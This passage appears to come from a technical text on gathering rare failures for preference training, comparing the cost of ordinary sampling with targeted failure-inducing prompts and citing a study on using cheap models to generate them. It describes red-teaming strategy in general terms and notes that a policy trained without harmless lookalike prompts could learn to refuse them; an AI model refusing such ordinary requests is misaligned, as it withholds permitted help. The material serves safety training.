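A developer who wants rare failures in the preference data can sample more responses to ordinary prompts or write prompts designed to cause failures. The table compares the cost of finding 100 failures each way, assuming that targeted prompts raise the failure rate to 1 in 100. It uses the earlier generation and scoring prices for an 8-billion-parameter model. It also assumes that an automatic detector catches every failure but flags 1% of acceptable responses, and that people check each flagged response for 65 cents, half the earlier crowd price for a pair.

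| | Ordinary prompts | Targeted prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Failure rate | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| Responses needed | 10 million | 10,000 |
| Generation and scoring | $950 | $1 |
| Responses flagged | 100,100 | 199 |
| Human checking | $65,000 | $130 |

Generating 10 million responses, or about 167 for each of 60,000 prompts, is affordable. The main burden is the human work of finding 100 real failures among 100,000 false alarms. Targeted prompts almost eliminate this work, although the table leaves out the effort of writing them.

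Drawing more samples per prompt also helps less if only certain prompts cause the failure. If one prompt in 10,000 causes it 10% of the time, the overall rate is still 1 in 100,000, but a set of 60,000 prompts contains only about six that can cause it. For each of those six, five samples have a 41% chance of including a failure, and 44 samples have a 99% chance. Sampling more than that produces more failures on the same six prompts, while new prompts could reveal other causes.

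On a fixed budget, many targeted prompts from a cheap model can be more useful than fewer, better prompts from an expensive one. Jones and colleagues compared the two options using models whose costs differed by a factor of 10 to 100. In one case, the cheap model produced the more dangerous prompt because it wrote more of them, even though the expensive model's prompts were more effective individually. Their forecasts were right about which model to use in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always picking the model that was more often the right choice. When the two options differed by more than a factor of 100, the forecasts were right 79% of the time.

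They also warn that a deliberate search for failures may find prompts so unusual that no user would write them, or miss common prompts that cause failures. A developer can correct for the first problem by estimating how often similar prompts occur in real use. If prompts like the targeted ones make up 1 in 10,000 real prompts and fail once in 100 attempts, they account for one failure per million responses. If the measured overall rate is ten failures per million, nine-tenths of the failures must come from prompts that the search hasn't covered.

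The two methods therefore work best together. Ordinary samples show how common failures are and which kinds of prompt cause them, and targeted prompts supply enough examples of each kind to label. A developer can then pair each failure with an acceptable response to the same prompt, and add pairs for similar but harmless prompts, with the helpful response as the chosen one. Without the harmless prompts, the policy could learn to refuse any prompt that resembles the targeted ones.
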